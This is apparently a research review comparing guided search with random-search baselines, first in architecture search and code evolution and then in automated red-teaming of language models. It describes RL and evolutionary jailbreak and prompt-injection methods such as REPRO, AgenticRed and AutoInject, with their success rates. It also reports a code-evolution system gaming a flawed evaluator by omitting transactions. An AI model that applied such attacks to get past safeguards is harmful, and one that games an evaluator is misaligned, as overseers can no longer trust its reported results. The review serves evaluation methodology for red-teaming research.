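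Feedback is useful in this space because similar designs have similar accuracies, a property that Ying and colleagues call locality. They measured the distance between two designs as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, where an edit changes one operation or adds or removes one connection. Accuracies stayed correlated up to a distance of about six edits. A random draw hits one of the very best designs only about once in 50,000 tries, but 35% of the space lies within six edits of one. Evolution can start from a nearby design and improve it step by step, which random search can't do. Evolution also had accurate scores to guide it, whereas ENAS, which relied on shared weights, lost to ten random draws in the same space.

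Random search can do well even in a large space, as it did in the DARTS space of about 10^18 designs. But it lost in Wen and colleagues' second experiment, on ImageNet, where the space held about 6.6 × 10^17 designs. They trained 256 random networks that ran within a narrow range of speeds on a mobile phone. Their predictor method also trained 256 networks in total and found more accurate ones at similar speeds. ProxylessNAS, which combines RL with weight sharing, did about as well as the predictor with roughly a fiftieth of the compute, so shared weights can guide a search well in some spaces.

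The two spaces probably gave different results because their designs vary by different amounts. According to White and colleagues, accuracies in the DARTS space lie close together, and random search has done badly on large, diverse spaces in other work. When Wen and colleagues predicted the accuracy of 100,000 random designs from their ImageNet space, without the speed limit, the predictions ran from 73% to 78%. They then trained ten designs spread across that range, and the ten ranked in almost exactly the predicted order.

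Beating random search shows that feedback helped, but very simple feedback may be enough. Local search trains every neighbour of the best design so far (usually every design one edit away), moves to the best of them, and repeats. White and colleagues describe it as a strong baseline in both small and large search spaces. A researcher who credits an elaborate search rule for good results should therefore compare it with local search too.

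Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, compared methods that draw designs from a sampler with methods that treat choosing a design and training its weights as two linked optimisation problems. They found the linked methods generally more accurate and efficient. A sampler can learn from feedback, so this isn't a test against random search. The comparison also draws on results from separate studies, and Yang and colleagues had shown that differences in training recipes can outweigh differences between search methods.

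### When random search is likely to be competitive

Random search's chances against a guided method depend mainly on four conditions:

- The share of good candidates. If a small share p of the space is good enough, about 3/p random draws give a 95% chance of including at least one such candidate. That means 30 draws if one candidate in ten is good enough, but 150,000 if only one in 50,000 is.
- The reliability of the score. Random search needs an accurate score to pick its winner, but a bad score can't steer it towards worse candidates, as it can with a guided method.
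- Structure that feedback can exploit. If similar candidates get similar scores, a guided method can improve on its early successes. Without some pattern of this sort, it has nothing to learn, and random search loses nothing by ignoring past results.
- The number of trials affordable. On NAS-Bench-101, guided methods needed about 25 results before they pulled ahead. Random search is competitive below such a threshold, and again when the budget is large enough to find a good candidate by chance.

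## Does the same thing happen when a language model proposes the candidates?

Researchers now also search by having a language model write candidate programs and testing each one automatically. This is closer to red-teaming than architecture search is, because the random draws come from a trained model. Even without feedback, the model's draws are informed guesses because it has learned from a huge amount of text and code, whereas a random network in architecture search reflects only the rules of the search space.

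The usual way to search with a language model is code evolution. The system keeps an archive of programs that scored well, shows some of them to the model, asks for a better one and tests the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made this approach well known, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open system of the same kind. Both have many parts, such as rules for choosing which programs to show the model.

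Developers often skip the comparison with random search. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that use a language model to propose improvements to recommendation and ranking software. None included a random-search baseline with an equal budget.

### Random search against ShinkaEvolve

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the comparison on nine mathematical problems. One was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each method had $20 of model use per problem, the same task description and models from the same family. They ran ShinkaEvolve for 500 to 800 generations and compared it with two simple methods:

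- Independent sampling asks the model for a program from scratch each time and keeps the best. This is random search as defined earlier, and it tried 2,000 programs.
- Sequential conditioned sampling writes 20 programs per round. From the second round on, each request includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds it starts again, for 1,200 programs in all.

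Sequential sampling does use some feedback. It never favours high scorers when picking the three programs, but it shows the model their scores.

All three methods found the same answer on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.3 for independent sampling, 1.8 for sequential sampling and 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling, which is pure random search, therefore did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, and sequential sampling did about as well.

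Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run might have changed some of these results. But they had adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it wasn't competitive with its defaults.

They also tested the simple methods on two kinds of programming task: writing heuristics for hard optimisation problems from past contests, and machine-learning competitions. On the latter, they compared the simple methods with AIDE, a system built for that purpose.

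| Task | Budget for each method | Rival | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

First drafts almost never ran in the competitions in the last row, so Gideoni and colleagues let both simple methods use the error messages to repair their programs. Independent sampling still lost eight times out of ten. Sequential sampling stayed competitive, which suggests that seeing earlier attempts helps more when a good first draft is rare.

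### What the prompt and the problem statement contributed

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as what sort of arrangement to try and which optimisation software might help. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a plain prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the hints made no difference, chance alone would produce a split this favourable to them one time in five.

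The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Giving every method the same prompt therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if the prompt was tuned for one of them.

Changing the problem statement made a larger difference. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible bound on a certain constant, and the standard version searches over functions described by four coefficients. In that version, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the formulas to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. As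 in architecture search, how people defined the search space affected the result more than the choice of search strategy did.

### Noisy scores led every search astray

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent designs, meaning programs that call a language model several times and combine the replies to answer a question. ShinkaEvolve, random search and an older system called ADAS each proposed designs and chose one by its accuracy on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, asking each question three times.

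On the 2025 competition, the accuracy of the chosen designs dropped by more than 10%. All of them did worse than a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over five or ten attempts at the same question. The majority vote's accuracy dropped by only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part of the designs' drop.

The rest came from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation of a design's accuracy to half a percentage point would require asking each question about 60 times. If each question were asked three times, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the top scorer among 50 equally good designs would look about five points better than it was.

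Over ten evaluations of each chosen design, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating random search's in a single evaluation, so the two were level. Gideoni and colleagues then had random search retest its most promising designs with more repetitions before choosing a winner. This more careful selection produced a design that beat those from all the other searches and did about as well as a majority vote of ten.

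### One run can name the wrong winner

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much luck affects such rankings. They ran each of three code-evolution systems, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks, whereas most papers report one run, or at most three. Each run had 200 iterations. From the logs they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs and iterations.

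The ranking often depended on the number of runs. On a task about broadcasting data at low cost, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run and first when each had 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on another task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

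The most striking score, AdaEvolve's 21,277 on a task about scheduling database transactions, was an error. It was about four times the best earlier result. The evaluator checked the transactions in a schedule but never checked whether any were missing, and AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of every 100. OpenEvolve's best program also left some out. Of the three, only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last.

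Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, which distorted even the single-run ranking. AdaEvolve led that ranking with an average of 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

Oved and colleagues plotted random search only as a reference line, so their study doesn't settle whether evolution beats it. The study does weaken any conclusion that depends on one run per method, including the ranks Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve.

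### Searching for prompts instead of programs

Random search had already done well on prompts for ordinary tasks. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for good separators, short pieces of text such as "Answer:" that stand between a question and the model's reply. They used text classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Their simplest method strung together random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tried 160 of these strings on 64 labelled examples, and kept the best.

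Across nine datasets, the winning strings improved accuracy by an average of 10% relative to "Answer:". Their accuracy was within 1% of that of methods in which a language model proposes new prompts after seeing how earlier ones scored. EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, did 3.4% better than the winning strings.

Random strings did well here only after selection, whereas in architecture search a single random draw was already nearly as good as the searched networks. On GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, a random string used without selection gave 46.9% accuracy, worse than the 50.5% for "Answer:". The best of 160 random strings gave 62.3%. Drawing the strings from a language model that had seen examples of the task raised the result only slightly, to 63.6%.

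Those experiments used small models and simple tasks. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested newer methods on a wider range. One of them, StablePrompt, uses RL to train a model that writes prompts. Chen froze that model so it never learned from the scores, and kept its best prompts. This procedure is random search with StablePrompt's proposal distribution.

| Task | Accuracy with RL | Accuracy with the model frozen |
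|---|---|---|
| Text classification (GLUE and SuperGLUE) | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Text classification (BIG-Bench) | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Text generation (BIG-Bench) | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| Working out an instruction from examples | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 55.9% | 54.1% |

RL made no detectable difference to classification but helped on the other three tasks. On working out instructions, random search with the frozen model caught up, reaching 48.6% accuracy, when Chen ran it for 100 rounds instead of 30. That still cost less than RL, $5.90 against $9.98, because a frozen model can run on a cheaper processor. RL did better at an equal number of rounds, so whether it was worth using depends on whether rounds or money is more limited.

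Chen also compared random search with GEPA, in which a language model reads records of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. On one model, the two had the same average accuracy over six benchmarks, and random search used 55% fewer evaluations. But the results varied widely by task. GEPA led by six points on questions that need several steps of research, while random search did better on tasks where the main difficulty was following precise instructions. Chen also gave random search a much longer run on one benchmark after a short run had done badly, which raised its average.

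### Where feedback was worth its cost

Guided search should win more easily when random draws are uninformed and good candidates are rare. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, found a large gap in such a case when searching for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect data by spreading it over many quantum bits. Their main method had language models evolve programs that generate codes. They compared this with random search and two genetic algorithms (evolutionary searches that alter candidates by fixed rules), none of which used a language model. The score added up how much data the best code could hold at each of eight layouts.

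| Method | Evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search over codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm over codes | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm over programs that generate codes | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language-model evolution, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |

At an equal budget, the genetic algorithm scored more than twice as high as random search. The score of 1,037 took far fewer evaluations but also came from a different search space, so we can't attribute its lead over random search to the search strategy alone.

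The score also didn't measure how well a code protects the data. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the data without being noticed, and a code of distance 2 can't correct even one error. The genetic algorithm reached a score of 1,037, but it found only codes of distance 2 or less, which nobody would use. The language-model search, whose feedback included a rough estimate of distance, found codes with distances up to 12.

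The gap was much smaller when the random draws came from a language model. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) searched for faster programs to solve least-squares problems, which fit a linear model to data. They used ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary method that Lange helped create. On one task, a ShinkaEvolve run of 200 programs found one 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, while the best of 200 independent drafts, the random-search baseline, was 1.48 times as fast. On both this task and a second one, ShinkaEvolve's program was about 1.15 times as fast as random search's.

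Pirazzini and Lange wrote that the single long run won, but "not by a large margin". They also divided the 200 programs among several shorter evolutionary runs. On the second task, two runs of 100 produced a slower program than random search, so a lead of 15% may be partly luck. The prompt mattered more. When they gave the model less background and a more basic starting program, 200 independent drafts brought no improvement.

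Evolution had a clearer advantage in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that manage mobile networks. Each method made 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Evolution improved throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why elaborate evolution often ties with random search. They used 40 optimisation contests from the same benchmark as Gideoni and colleagues, and gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem. Their version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402 points and random search scored 1,426, a negligible difference. ShinkaEvolve spent many of its tokens showing the model archived programs, so it could test only 27 programs per problem, compared with 96 for random search.

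Independent refinement, a simpler way of using feedback, beat both evolution and random search with a score of 1,560. In this method, the model writes a program, sees its scores and errors, and revises it for up to six turns before starting afresh. A tie between evolution and random search therefore doesn't show that feedback is useless, because using feedback in a complicated way may cancel out the gain from it. On ten newer contests, however, random search scored 75.2% and independent refinement 73.2%, a difference too small to show which is better.

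Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, also got good results from simple feedback. They repeatedly asked a model to edit the best program found so far, and they allowed every method the same number of model-written programs. This approach beat random search on circle packing and did about as well as random search on a problem about sets of whole numbers.

They also tried training the model during the search, by making small random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that scored well. On circle packing, training raised the average score of the model's programs, but the best one scored lower than the best program found by random search with the untrained model. A search keeps only its best candidate, so training that improves a model's average output can still make the search worse if it also makes the output less varied.

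## How do learned and evolutionary red-teaming methods search, and what are they compared with?

Loss of variety has been a problem for attackers trained with reinforcement learning (RL) since at least 2022, and much of the later work tries to fix it. Evolutionary methods usually leave the attacker model unchanged and improve a collection of prompts instead. Some papers in both families compare their method with an untrained attacker or with a version that has part of the search switched off, but these comparisons often don't make clear how much the search contributed.

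### How an RL attacker learns

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of learned red-teaming. In each round, the attacker model π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, the target writes a reply y, and the judge gives the reply a score R(y), with higher scores for worse replies. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts with higher-than-expected scores more likely.

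The attacker could raise its score by drifting into gibberish that happens to set off the judge. To prevent this, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z)) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is very large, the attacker hardly changes, and the method behaves almost like its no-feedback control.

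The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

π*(x|z) ∝ π_ref(x|z) · e^(R(x)/β)

Here R(x) is the average score that prompt x earns. Suppose every prompt either always succeeds, with a score of 1, or always fails, with a score of 0. The ideal attacker then makes every successful prompt more likely, relative to the failures, by the same factor, e^(1/β). It writes successful prompts more often than the starting model does, but in the same proportions. In this ideal case, RL needs fewer calls to the target than random search with the starting model, but finds nothing that a long enough random search would miss.

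Real training falls short of the ideal because the attacker learns only from prompts it has written itself. Once it finds a few that work, training makes it write them more often, and it stops trying others. Hong and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't reward new prompts. A larger β keeps more variety but holds the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at red-teaming.

### The untrained attacker as a baseline

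Perez and colleagues tested both the starting model and the trained one, and they trained with three penalty strengths. The table also gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Untrained, shown high-scoring examples | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on questions that had worked | 8.7% | 49.8 |
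| RL, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| RL, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| RL, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |

RL started from the fine-tuned model, so RL itself contributed the rise from 8.7% to 42.3%. A random control for RL alone would sample from the fine-tuned model without further training, while a control for the whole method would sample from the model before fine-tuning.

These percentages don't account for training. The fine-tuned model was trained on the 18,444 successes among the untrained attacker's 500,000 questions. RL then required more calls to the target, but the training details give only a batch size of 16, not the number of steps. Even so, RL probably finds more offensive replies in total. If RL training used T calls, the untrained attacker could have found about 0.037T more failures with them. After training, the RL attacker finds 0.386 more failures per question than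 the untrained one, so it makes up the difference within about 0.1T questions, even if it found nothing during training. This calculation ignores the computation needed to update a model with 280 billion parameters.

Counting *distinct* failures might give a different result. In the untrained attacker's questions, 70.5% of three-word sequences were unique, compared with 23.3% for the most aggressive RL version. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of failure are possible may learn more from 1,000 varied questions with 37 failures than from 1,000 similar ones with 423.

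Simple feedback also did surprisingly well. Perez and colleagues repeated the example-based method with a smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters and a stronger preference for high-scoring examples. The attacker drew offensive replies to 13.4% of its questions, about as many as RL with the strong penalty. Its Self-BLEU was 33.7, close to the 32.5 of the same model without examples. But 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 14% for that RL version, so it may have found a more obvious kind of failure.

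*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller study along the same lines, shows how much RL's results depend on the model it starts from. The untrained attacker drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, and the best RL attacker 68.91%. However, the best attacker started from a fine-tuned model that already scored 42.05%, so about 40 of the 67 points between it and the untrained attacker were there before RL began. When RL started from a weaker fine-tuned model, it raised the rate only from 3.71% to 4.15%.

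### Paying the attacker for variety

Hong and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by changing what the attacker earns. Their method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, adds two kinds of reward to the standard objective:

R(y) − β · D_KL − λ_E · log π(x|z) + Σ λ_i · B_i(x)

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which gives a larger reward for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to generate and so keeps its choices random. The B terms are novelty rewards. One is higher when a prompt shares few word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other is higher when its meaning, as measured by a separate language model, is far from theirs. The reward for an attack therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it.

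Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 as the attacker and compared the curiosity method with ordinary RL, with RL that rewards varied *replies*, and with an untrained attacker, with and without examples. When the target had to continue film reviews, the three RL methods drew similar shares of toxic replies, but the curiosity method wrote more varied prompts. When the target had to follow instructions, the curiosity method did better on both measures.

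They calculated success over every prompt the attacker wrote during training, so an RL method's early failures lower its score. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, scored the RL attacker only after training.

Zheng and colleagues ran five RL methods, including the curiosity method, with the same training code and 50,000 calls to the target each. The methods differed only in their novelty rewards and in how they discouraged gibberish. This setup avoids the differences in training recipes that confounded comparisons in architecture search. But all five train the attacker, and the benchmark includes no frozen attacker for comparison.

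That control could matter because the main score rewards variety as well as toxicity. It multiplies each prompt's toxicity score by its diversity score and adds up the results, leaving out gibberish. None of the five methods scored above 0.5. An untrained attacker would probably draw fewer toxic replies but write more varied prompts, so how far behind it would be is unclear from these results. The control would also be easy to run, since each experiment took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics card and a frozen attacker would skip the training updates.

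Zheng and colleagues also found that removing the drift penalty alone from the curiosity method made little difference, although they call the penalty essential. Performance fell sharply only when they also removed LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Like the penalty, LoRA limits how much training can change a model, so the attacker may need some such limit, but not necessarily this penalty.

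### Several attempts at the same goal

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red-teaming into two steps. A language model first produces a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. An attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it is given. Because the goals differ, the attacks should differ too.

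The attacker still tended to reuse one style for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues gave it several attempts in a row. In multi-step RL, the attacker sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, it earns a diversity reward:

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

The final version first removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its goal, so the diversity reward mainly measures differences in style. The total reward is the product of success, diversity, closeness to an example, and brevity, so an attacker can't make up for very low diversity with high success alone.

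They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, training each RL version three times. In the table, a higher diversity score means more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary RL | 96% | 0.02 |
| RL with curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 |
| RL with a separate reward for each goal | 89% | 0.11 |
| Multi-step RL | 86% | 0.15 |
| Multi-step RL, rewarding varied style | 79% | 0.14 |

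The gap between 1% and 96% is far larger than any that random baselines revealed in architecture search, and is good evidence that RL changed how often attacks succeed. It is weaker evidence about attacks on particular requests, because the success rates come from a general moderation tool that flags any unsafe reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the goal the attacker had received, ordinary RL succeeded 0% of the time, RL with a separate reward for each goal 15%, and multi-step RL 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to ignore the goal and draw out whatever unsafe content was easiest to get.

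Prompt injection through web pages and tool outputs gave a cleaner test because success was measured only by whether the attack achieved its goal. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the attacker trained with multi-step RL 42%, with similar diversity (0.23 and 0.20). If every goal were equally hard and attempts were independent, the untrained attacker would need about 27 attempts to match the trained attacker's success rate on one attempt. Whether training is worthwhile then depends on how many goals the trained attacker is used for, and this experiment tested 1,102.

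The untrained attacker wasn't doing random search, because each attacker made its ten attempts per goal at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. Random search needs independent draws, so a proper control would sample ten attempts per goal from the same untrained model at a higher temperature and count the goal as achieved if any of them worked.

### Evolving prompts

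Evolutionary red-teaming keeps the best prompts (selection), alters them (mutation) and merges parts of several (recombination). Mutations in architecture search were usually small random edits, but in red-teaming a language model often rewrites the prompt and may be given the target's last refusal, so a single mutation can be a well-informed new attempt.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the selection step to preserve variety. It keeps an archive with a slot for each category of attack and stores the best prompt in each slot. A new prompt competes only with the prompt in its own slot, so one very successful attack can't displace the rest. Beutel and colleagues note that this takes more human curation, because people have to choose which kinds of variety to preserve. A random control could keep the slots and the judge but have the model write every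 prompt from scratch for its category. Any advantage Rainbow Teaming had over this control would come from building on earlier prompts.

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combines all three operations with a rule for choosing among 58 mutation strategies. The program starts with 24 prompts and keeps at least the best three in each later generation. A small language model rewrites and merges the successful prompts to make new ones. The program favours strategies that have worked before or that suit the latest kind of refusal. It stops when the judge accepts a reply as harmful.

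REPRO succeeded on every request in its main tests, which covered 36 target models. Alotaibi and Ahmed say these results aren't a controlled comparison with other methods. They copied the baseline figures from earlier papers, which used different judges, model versions and budgets. On Llama 2, the table lists success rates of 100% for REPRO and 4% for PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly revises one prompt. PAIR was designed to make about 20 calls per request, while REPRO runs until it succeeds or reaches its limit, and in one case it made 5,589 calls.

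Alotaibi and Ahmed's claim that REPRO is roughly 417 times more efficient than a rival called adaptive random search has a similar problem, because they compared REPRO's median of 24 calls with the rival's maximum of 10,000. Adaptive random search also isn't random search as defined here, because it uses the target's word probabilities to guide its changes to a handwritten template.

The median of 24 calls is also the size of the first population. Among 211 requests with detailed records, the program solved more than half before evolution began. The first population sometimes used earlier feedback, so these successes may not all be due to random search. Up to eight of its 24 prompts could come from a store of attacks that had worked on earlier requests, and the calls that found those attacks don't count towards the 24. Alotaibi and Ahmed leave runs with an empty store and a fresh set of strategies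 to future work.

They did empty the store for an experiment that removed one part of REPRO at a time. Each version had 50 requests and up to 100 generations per request.

| Version | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100% | 98% |
| Random choice of mutation strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No recombination | 90% | 90% |
| No guaranteed survival of the best prompts | 90% | 94% |
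| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

The second row is a partial random control. It chooses strategies uniformly at random instead of by the learned rule, but keeps selection and recombination. The random version solved about nine requests in ten, and the learned rule added 8 to 12 points. Each version ran only once. None of the pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. At most six requests changed outcome in any comparison, which was too few for any difference to reach significance.

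No version removed all the feedback at once. A full control would keep drawing fresh populations of 24 from the same starting prompt, with the same judge and the same limit on calls. Using the same judge matters because REPRO stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply, so any wrongly accepted reply counts as a success. Random search would benefit from the same errors. In a check of 365 replies, REPRO's judge and GPT-4 disagreed on 60. In 54 of those, REPRO's judge accepted a reply that GPT-4 classed as a refusal, which makes it the more lenient of the two, although Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as the stricter. Wrongly accepted replies may therefore have raised REPRO's success rates.

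### Evolving the attack program

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that produce prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. In each generation, GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier attack programs with their success rates and writes three new programs. The system tests each on 16 requests, retests the best on 50 and adds it to the archive. Over ten generations, it tries 30 programs.

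The best program reached a 96% success rate on Llama 2, compared with about 50% for the better of the two programs in the starting archive. On two other small open models, the best programs reached 98% and 100%. Some of the evolved programs run an evolutionary search themselves, so their success rates reflect two nested searches.

To test the effect of selection, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5 write one program per generation instead of three. The best score was 6% lower, and they conclude that selection is important. But the change also cut the number of programs from 30 to 10, and the best of 30 draws will usually beat the best of 10 even if nothing is learned between generations. The scores are also noisy. On a test of 16 requests, the measured success rate of a program with a true rate of 90% would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so the system may often pick a lucky program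 over a better one.

Other experiments suggest that the system's starting point matters. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger program from the starting archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search made only small gains. Both changes affect the proposal distribution. The model's proposals also kept repeating a few familiar ideas, and attack templates appeared in all ten generations for one target. This repetition resembles the collapse seen in RL, although here the model's weights stayed fixed.

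A random control would sample 30 programs from GPT-5, showing it only the starting archive each time, and apply the same tests to all of them. Gideoni and colleagues used this kind of independent sampling on mathematical problems.

Yuan and colleagues report that the best program for Llama 2 needed 45 calls per success on DeepSeek-R1 and 957 on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those figures cover using the finished program, not the calls made while evolving it. Leaving out the evolution calls is reasonable when the program will be reused on many models, but not when judging whether evolution found it more efficiently than random draws would have.

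### Controls in a sample of seven papers

The table below covers seven papers, three of them from 2025 or 2026. It is a small sample, not a census.

| Paper | What it searches with | Closest thing to a random control | What the success rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues (2022) | RL | Untrained attacker | Questions written after training |
| *No Offense Taken* (2023) | RL | Untrained attacker | Questions from each attacker |
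| Hong and colleagues (2024) | RL with novelty rewards | Untrained attacker, with and without examples | Every prompt written during training |
| Beutel and colleagues (2024) | Multi-step RL | Untrained attacker at temperature 0 | Ten attempts per goal after training |
| Zheng and colleagues (2025) | Five RL methods | None among the five | Prompts from all 50,000 training calls |
| Yuan and colleagues (2026) | Evolution of attack programs | One new program per generation instead of three | Requests given to the finished program |
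| Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) | Evolution of prompts | Random choice of mutation strategy | Requests solved before the search stops |

All four papers from before 2025 include an untrained attacker, and none of the three later ones does. Seven papers are too few to show a trend, but the change makes sense, because early researchers had few automated methods to compare with and an untrained model was the natural baseline. Later researchers could compare their methods with many published attacks, often by copying the published results. Beating those attacks shows that a new system does well under its own conditions, but not whether the gain comes from the search strategy or from a better attacker model, better starting prompts or a larger budget.

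Even the untrained attackers in the older papers are mostly baselines for random *sampling*, because their success rates are averaged over attempts. A random *search* baseline would count as successful if any attempt worked within a budget that includes the calls the other method used for training.

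## What would a fair random baseline for prompt attacks look like?

A random baseline's usefulness for judging a prompt attack depends first on its proposal distribution, because uniformly random text is almost all gibberish. The baseline and the attack also need the same budget and the same way of counting successes.

### Five ways to draw prompts at random

Random tokens make the weakest baseline. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as paying bills and may read instructions that an attacker has planted. The planted instruction alone succeeded 11.2% of the time against one small open model and 6.7% against another. With random text added around it, the rates were 9.7% and 5.9%. Beating this baseline shows that an attack's wording matters, which few people would doubt.

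A stronger option is to keep the request and change it at random, for instance by altering some of its characters. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that such random changes are a "cheap yet effective" way to get past safety training. This baseline needs no attacker model, so if an attack written by a language model beats it, the advantage could come from the search or from the model's skill at writing.

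Some of the successes of random changes are due to randomness in the target's replies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), text prompts that had drawn a harmful reply did so again only about 30% of the time when resent. A red-teamer should therefore also try sending the unchanged request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2, each 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported rate of 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a new attack's best result from many attempts show that the attack clearly beats repeated sampling.

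Red-teamers can also draw random combinations from a fixed set of tactics. Alotaibi and Ahmed did something similar when they chose among their 58 mutation strategies at random. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats the choice of tactic as a problem of deciding which attacks in a library to try first when attempts are limited. Trying them in random order shows how good the library is. Sorting them by past success rates adds earlier feedback, and the order can also be updated with new results after each request. If two of ten attacks work on a request, a random order finds one of them within three attempts 53% of the time, so a good library can make any scheduler seem effective.

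The remaining two options are controls that use no feedback. For RL, the control is random search with the untrained attacker model, given the same instructions, examples and starting prompts.

Chen and colleagues ran two such controls for AutoInject, which uses RL to train a small language model to write injections. Both controls froze the model's weights. In one control, feedback still guided the search, because a second model compared each new candidate with the best so far and the frozen model received information from these comparisons. The other dropped the comparisons and kept the best candidate, which makes it random search. On the harder of two targets, it succeeded in 17% of cases, compared with 37% for the full method.

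For evolutionary search, the control keeps the starting prompts, mutations and recombination but picks parents regardless of their scores. Real and colleagues' algorithm does this when it draws one population member per cycle. In prompt evolution, the language model that rewrites the prompts often sees the target's last refusal or the earlier scores, so the control has to hide both. Random selection can also let prompts drift from good handwritten starting points. Beating the control might then show only that selection prevented this damage, so a version that always mutates the original prompts is worth adding.

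| Source of random prompts | What a better result than this baseline can show |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | Sensible wording helps |
| Random changes to a request | The attacker model and the search help, taken together |
| Random combinations of tactics | Choosing among the tactics helps |
| Untrained attacker model | Training helps |
| Evolution with random selection | Selection helps |

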